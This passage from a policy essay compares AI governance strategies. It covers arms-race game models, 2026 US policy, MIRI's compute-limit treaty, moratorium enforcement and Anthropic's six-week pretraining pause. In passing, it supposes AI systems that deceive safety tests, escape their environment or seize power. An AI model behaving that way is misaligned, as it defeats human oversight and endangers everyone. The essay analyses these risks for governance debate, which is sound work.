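Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table matches their text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will show restraint too, so imperfect verification might be enough. But they chose the numbers to illustrate their conclusion, and another of their examples shows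 how easily restraint can fail. Suppose the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build one. It would hold back only if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a more neutral model. Two identical countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs are reduced by c to reflect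 the added risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the loss, while joint restraint is stable if the loss is larger. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the countries race if c is 1 but can sustain joint restraint if c is 3. Joint acceleration is stable in both cases, because once one country has accelerated, the other loses c anyway and does better by accelerating too.

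Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. If breaking the arrangement provokes a country's rival into accelerating permanently, restraint can hold when AGI is unlikely in any one round and steady development benefits the countries more in the meantime than a joint race. This supports preferring cooperation on long timelines, as in the heat map. When AGI is close, the countries have few rounds of steady development left to lose, and the benefit of reaching AGI first outweighs that loss.

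*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the two states to be unequal, and each chooses to pause or to race. Informed by expert surveys, the paper assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of that. The paper's formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states.

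| Conditions | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Both pause, whatever they expect of the other, if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds the states face a trust dilemma. Uncertainty encourages restraint because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

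Strategic advantage aims for a large lead, but such a lead would make the leader more careful and tempt the follower to gamble. Suppose the conditions in the first row hold, except that the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good. The follower keeps racing until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as that.

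The three models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman assume that the dangers far outweigh the benefits of winning, while the other two leave that open. The models also differ on the alternative to racing. For Katzke and Futerman, it is not building superintelligence at all. In the RAND model, it is slower development that still ends in AGI. Roussel and colleagues call theirs a moratorium, but in their equations a state that pauses can still win the race, without any risk. This makes pausing look better than a real moratorium, under which nobody would have superintelligence for years. It also explains why it can make sense for a state to pause alone in their model but not in RAND's, where one country accelerating is enough to cause the harm.

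All three agree that joint restraint can last if governments believe the shared danger outweighs what they would gain by getting ahead. Roussel's team thinks governments are taking the danger more seriously, but concedes in an accompanying essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, that current investment suggests the major powers still see more to gain from racing. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is in nobody's interest because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk.

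The shared danger grows as alignment gets harder, so the models broadly fit the heat map, in which racing looks best when alignment is easy. But the models describe what self-interested states would do, while the heat map is meant to show what advocates should want. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is rational for each state, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Recommending strategic advantage in that case also requires showing that no agreement could change the payoffs, for example by penalising a state that races.

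### American policy in 2026

The American government gained a good deal of control over frontier AI in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

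In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). Aschenbrenner had predicted that national security officials would become heavily involved around this time.

These measures match only part of the plan. Officials can now influence when a company releases a model, but the companies still own their models and compete with one another, and none of the measures merges them or creates a national computing project. Strategic advantage also uses export controls to slow foreign rivals, whereas in June the Commerce Department used them to hold back an American company. The policy is closer to a strict and somewhat opaque form of regulation. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according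 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), which is a poor precedent for a strategy that depends on public accountability. Officials could also fairly easily turn powers like these into control over research, the kind of drift Convergence Analysis warns about.

The United States has a large lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. The estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller.

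The American lead in models is much smaller, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Even allowing for unreleased American models, the lead is far too small to let one government stop everyone else. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to keep a decisive lead for long.

China may not be racing to build superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. If so, an American crash programme meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

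## Global moratorium

A global moratorium would stop or slow the development of more powerful AI everywhere until safeguards exist. Weaker AI would stay available, and researchers would use the extra time to work on alignment and defences. Under the other two strategies, somebody keeps building more powerful AI. Martin and colleagues consider a moratorium the safest of the three strategies and the hardest to achieve.

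### Limits on training, chips and research

Nobody can measure what a system can do before it exists, so most plans limit the computing power used to train it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one basic step of arithmetic. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few manufacturers, so inspectors could in principle find the chips and check what they are being used for.

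The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has published a detailed plan of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

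Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model.

Better algorithms would gradually undo these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would no longer need approval. Over 20 years the factor would be about 3.5 billion. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about two years' worth of progress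 on its own.

The plan therefore bans some research too, a step it describes as "normally a bad idea". According to the plan, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm without owning a data centre, although testing it at scale would still require chips that inspectors can see.

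The coalition would respond to countries that refuse to join with export controls, then sanctions, then unspecified ways of disrupting their AI work, which presumably include sabotage. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and would create powers that governments could abuse. They consider the alternative worse, since as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

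### When to stop, and for how long

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with countries immediately passing laws to ban AI that improves other AI or can escape its environment, and to require licences for large models. The aim is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement stable while scientists learned how to build TAI that people can control.

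Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a treaty whose signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training, but only once AI gets too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds a compute threshold that triggers audits and a network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development.

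| Plan | Halt begins | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Immediately | 20 years |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | When safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable | No fixed term |
| MIRI's agreement | Once the coalition has formed, perhaps after milder stages | As long as necessary, possibly decades |

A conditional treaty is easier to sign because it requires little of governments until the institutes warn of danger. But MIRI's team argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. If a dangerous model already exists, governments must also control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring than controlling training does.

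The treaty also depends on tests that a deceptive system may pass. It should work best at the lower levels of the difficulty scale, where systems don't hide their faults, but the heat map supports a moratorium least at those levels. Martin and colleagues suggest some triggers, including signs that AI can fully replace human scientists. Those signs would come too late, because such a system would be very close to TAI by their own definition. Another trigger is the first time an unaligned AI deliberately kills someone, which might not happen before a much larger disaster.

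Deciding when to lift a halt requires just as much judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until there is an alignment field with several years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but prefer an agreement that allows for a much longer one, since leaders could end it early. At level 10 of the scale, where no alignment method works, these conditions would never be met.

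The plans also make different demands on China. One critic of *A Narrow Path* points out that it relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, which China's system doesn't really allow. During an air pollution campaign that began in 2013, some local officials evaded their own government's rules by switching off monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The critic considers China's civil nuclear sector, where international inspectors work alongside competent state agencies, a better model. MIRI's plan is less exposed to this problem because the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently.

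### Where the heat map favours it

A moratorium is the preferred strategy in two regions of the chart, for different reasons. One is at level 8 and above when TAI is less than about ten years away. Martin and colleagues call a race to build something that nobody can control a "suicide race". It makes no difference whether an American company, the Chinese army or a careful non-profit wins, because any TAI would pursue its own goals and try to seize power. Governments therefore mainly need to show one another that they are in this situation.

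The report's timeline cutoff for preferring a moratorium is unclear. Its discussion gives ten years, but its summary favours a moratorium for short and moderate timelines, which would extend to 20 years. The report prefers cooperative development for longer timelines, so if alignment is very hard and TAI is 10 to 20 years away, it could favour either strategy.

The other region covers extremely short timelines, even where alignment is easier. The report's example was 2027, then two to three years away, so an equally short timeline now would end around 2029. The argument here is mainly about misuse. TAI would probably invent at least some weapons that are easier to use than to stop, and a society with only a few years to adapt would be badly exposed to them even if every system obeyed its owner. A hurried developer might also deploy a misaligned system that it could have fixed with a little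 more time.

This argument doesn't clearly separate a moratorium from strategic advantage, which the report favours when alignment is easy and TAI is less than five years away. Both strategies aim to keep powerful AI from spreading before defences are ready, a moratorium by stopping everyone from developing it and strategic advantage by putting one government in control. The report doesn't say at what point below five years the preference changes, or why it should change there. The choice probably depends less on when TAI arrives than on how large the leader's advantage is and whether its rivals would accept a treaty, neither of which the chart includes.

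Very short timelines also leave the least time to negotiate. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that governments either prepare a moratorium while progress is slow or act together after a sudden leap frightens them. As precedents, they cite the limits on nuclear and chemical weapons, which they consider partly successful, and those on biological weapons and human cloning, which they consider more so. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and human cloning never offered much military or commercial advantage.

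### The dispute over enforcement

One reader on LessWrong called a moratorium basically intractable without a totalitarian world government that policed every personal computer. The reader argued that stopping only large training runs would delay dangerous AI only slightly, perhaps by a year or two. Researchers would turn to small experiments and discover more efficient algorithms, until eventually a home computer would be enough to create dangerous AI.

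Another reader answered that controlling computing power would be harder than controlling pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals use to make methamphetamine, but that similar methods would work. One objection was that some pseudoephedrine always gets past the controls, and a single lapse with AI might kill most of humanity. The reader replied that a lapse is only that dangerous if a few chips are enough to build superintelligence, and that many years would probably pass between the first multi-billion-dollar project capable of building it and a version that runs on a few consumer chips.

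A rough calculation partly supports the defender of a moratorium. Going from a $5 billion project to a $5,000 computer requires a millionfold reduction in cost. If algorithms improved threefold each year and the price of computing stayed the same, that would take between 12 and 13 years. If chips also became 30% better value each year, it would take about ten. A $500,000 cluster, small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's plan, would become dangerous after eight or nine years even without cheaper chips.

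So controls on chips could work for much more than a year or two, but not for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for unless research slowed as well. The threefold rate also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. AI that automates research could make that rate much higher, which is a reason to start a moratorium before such systems exist.

The sceptical reader also argued that people don't need superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, because existing open-weight models such as Llama 3 70B already contain a lot of knowledge about genetic engineering. But no strategy can recall those models. This is a good reason to build biological defences during a moratorium, but it does little to justify allowing more capable models.

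### Overhang and partial failure

Even if everyone obeyed a moratorium, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended if chips had kept improving in the meantime, a problem known as hardware overhang. If chips' value for money improved by 30% a year, for example, the same budget would buy about 190 times as much computing power after 20 years. The resulting systems could be too capable for any of the safety methods that researchers had tested on weaker ones.

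Martin and colleagues would deal with this by lifting the restrictions gradually. That helps only if governments still control the chips when the ban ends. A country that abandoned the agreement early could use its chips at once, leaving others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues note that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this option because people would also lose today's AI. Instead, they rely on inspections and a strong will to enforce the rules.

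Martin's worst case is a moratorium that careful developers obey while secret military projects and companies in other countries carry on. The careful developers then lose the lead they need under either of the other strategies, and have fewer defences when someone else builds a dangerous system. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

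The warning about partial failure assumes that alignment is feasible. At level 10, a careful developer could only use its lead to wait, so even a poorly enforced moratorium would be better than none. At levels 1 to 5, losing the lead could be disastrous. Partial failure is therefore most dangerous at the levels where a moratorium is already hardest to justify, except on very short timelines.

### What if nobody knows how hard alignment is?

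The most important objection to the heat map is that nobody knows which cell describes our situation. A LessWrong reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because we could lose everything to misalignment, while a moratorium mostly delays the benefits of AI. The reader made an exception for a moratorium reasonably likely to prevent friendly AI permanently.

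Martin conceded that uncertainty strengthens the case for a moratorium, but added that a moratorium can fail, and that losing a lead and then suffering a catastrophe someone else caused is just as bad as causing one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that alignment is very hard, and q the probability that a moratorium holds. Extinction is worth 0. Cooperative development is worth 90 if alignment is not very hard and 0 if it is, so its average value is 90(1 − p). A moratorium that holds is worth 80 in either case, because people lose some benefits of AI. A moratorium that fails is worth 50 if alignment is not very hard, because careful developers have lost their lead, and 0 if it is. The average value of attempting a moratorium is therefore 80q + 50(1 − q)(1 − p).

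The two strategies are equally good when q = 40(1 − p)/(30 + 50p). The last column of the table assumes that failure does less damage, so a failed moratorium is worth 80 instead of 50 when alignment is not very hard.

| Chance that alignment is very hard (p) | Value of cooperative development | Break-even q | Break-even q if failure does less damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | None | None |
| 0.2 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
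| 0.3 | 63 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

If p is below about 0.11, even a moratorium that is certain to hold is not worthwhile. Above that, the reader's argument works if enforcement is good enough. At p = 0.3, the moratorium needs a 62% chance of holding, which seems a lot to expect given the difficulties above. At p = 0.6, a 27% chance is enough. If a failed moratorium would do little damage, much weaker evidence would be enough to justify supporting one.

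Martin also counted the low chance of adoption against a moratorium, but a treaty that nobody signs has different consequences from one that people secretly break. If governments ignore the campaign, careful developers keep their lead, and advocates mainly lose time and political capital. For someone deciding what to campaign for, q should therefore be the chance that a moratorium holds *once governments have adopted it*. The chance of adoption matters mostly for deciding whether the campaign is worth the effort.

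### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four scenarios and cites the Convergence Analysis report as one of the two earlier works most similar to it. Barnett and Scher favour a scenario that begins with an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to stop AI development on demand, and leads to an international halt. Their US National Project scenario is close to the strategic advantage strategy in the Convergence Analysis report. Their Light-Touch scenario resembles the present, with private companies and few rules, so it is a weaker arrangement than the report's cooperative development strategy. They also rate the level of each risk.

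| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the fourth scenario, which has no counterpart in the Convergence comparison, countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to a decisive advantage, so development could stay slow without a treaty. Security would have to keep terrorists out but still let rival states see what was happening and interfere. Large projects are visible now because they need thousands of chips, but more efficient algorithms would gradually make them easier to hide. Sabotage could also escalate into war.

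Like the colours of the heat map, these ratings come from in-house analysis, and MIRI already regards loss of control as the default outcome. They are best compared with the hard end of the heat map, where the two organisations largely agree. The low rating for war also seems generous, since members of a halt might have to enforce it against a determined outsider.

The off switch is useful even to people who reject this pessimism, because governments could build it before settling how hard alignment is and decide later whether to use it. It would also raise q in the example above, since inspectors and chip registers would already be in place when a moratorium began.

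### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a small unilateral pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from vast amounts of text. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

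It does much less to delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the median effect at only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does everyone else's.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same organisation's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would continue working with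 the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but doesn't present his proposals as a step towards a moratorium. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but promises to stop if it ever seems impossible to build AI safely. That exception roughly matches the hard end of the heat map. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

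The AI Futures Project had published its own plan for such a slowdown in July. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the plan aimed to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. That delay is far longer than one company can achieve.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's own delay shows why credible evidence of a slowdown matters. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access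 its employees have, so they may be able to settle the question, but a rival government would want its own inspectors.
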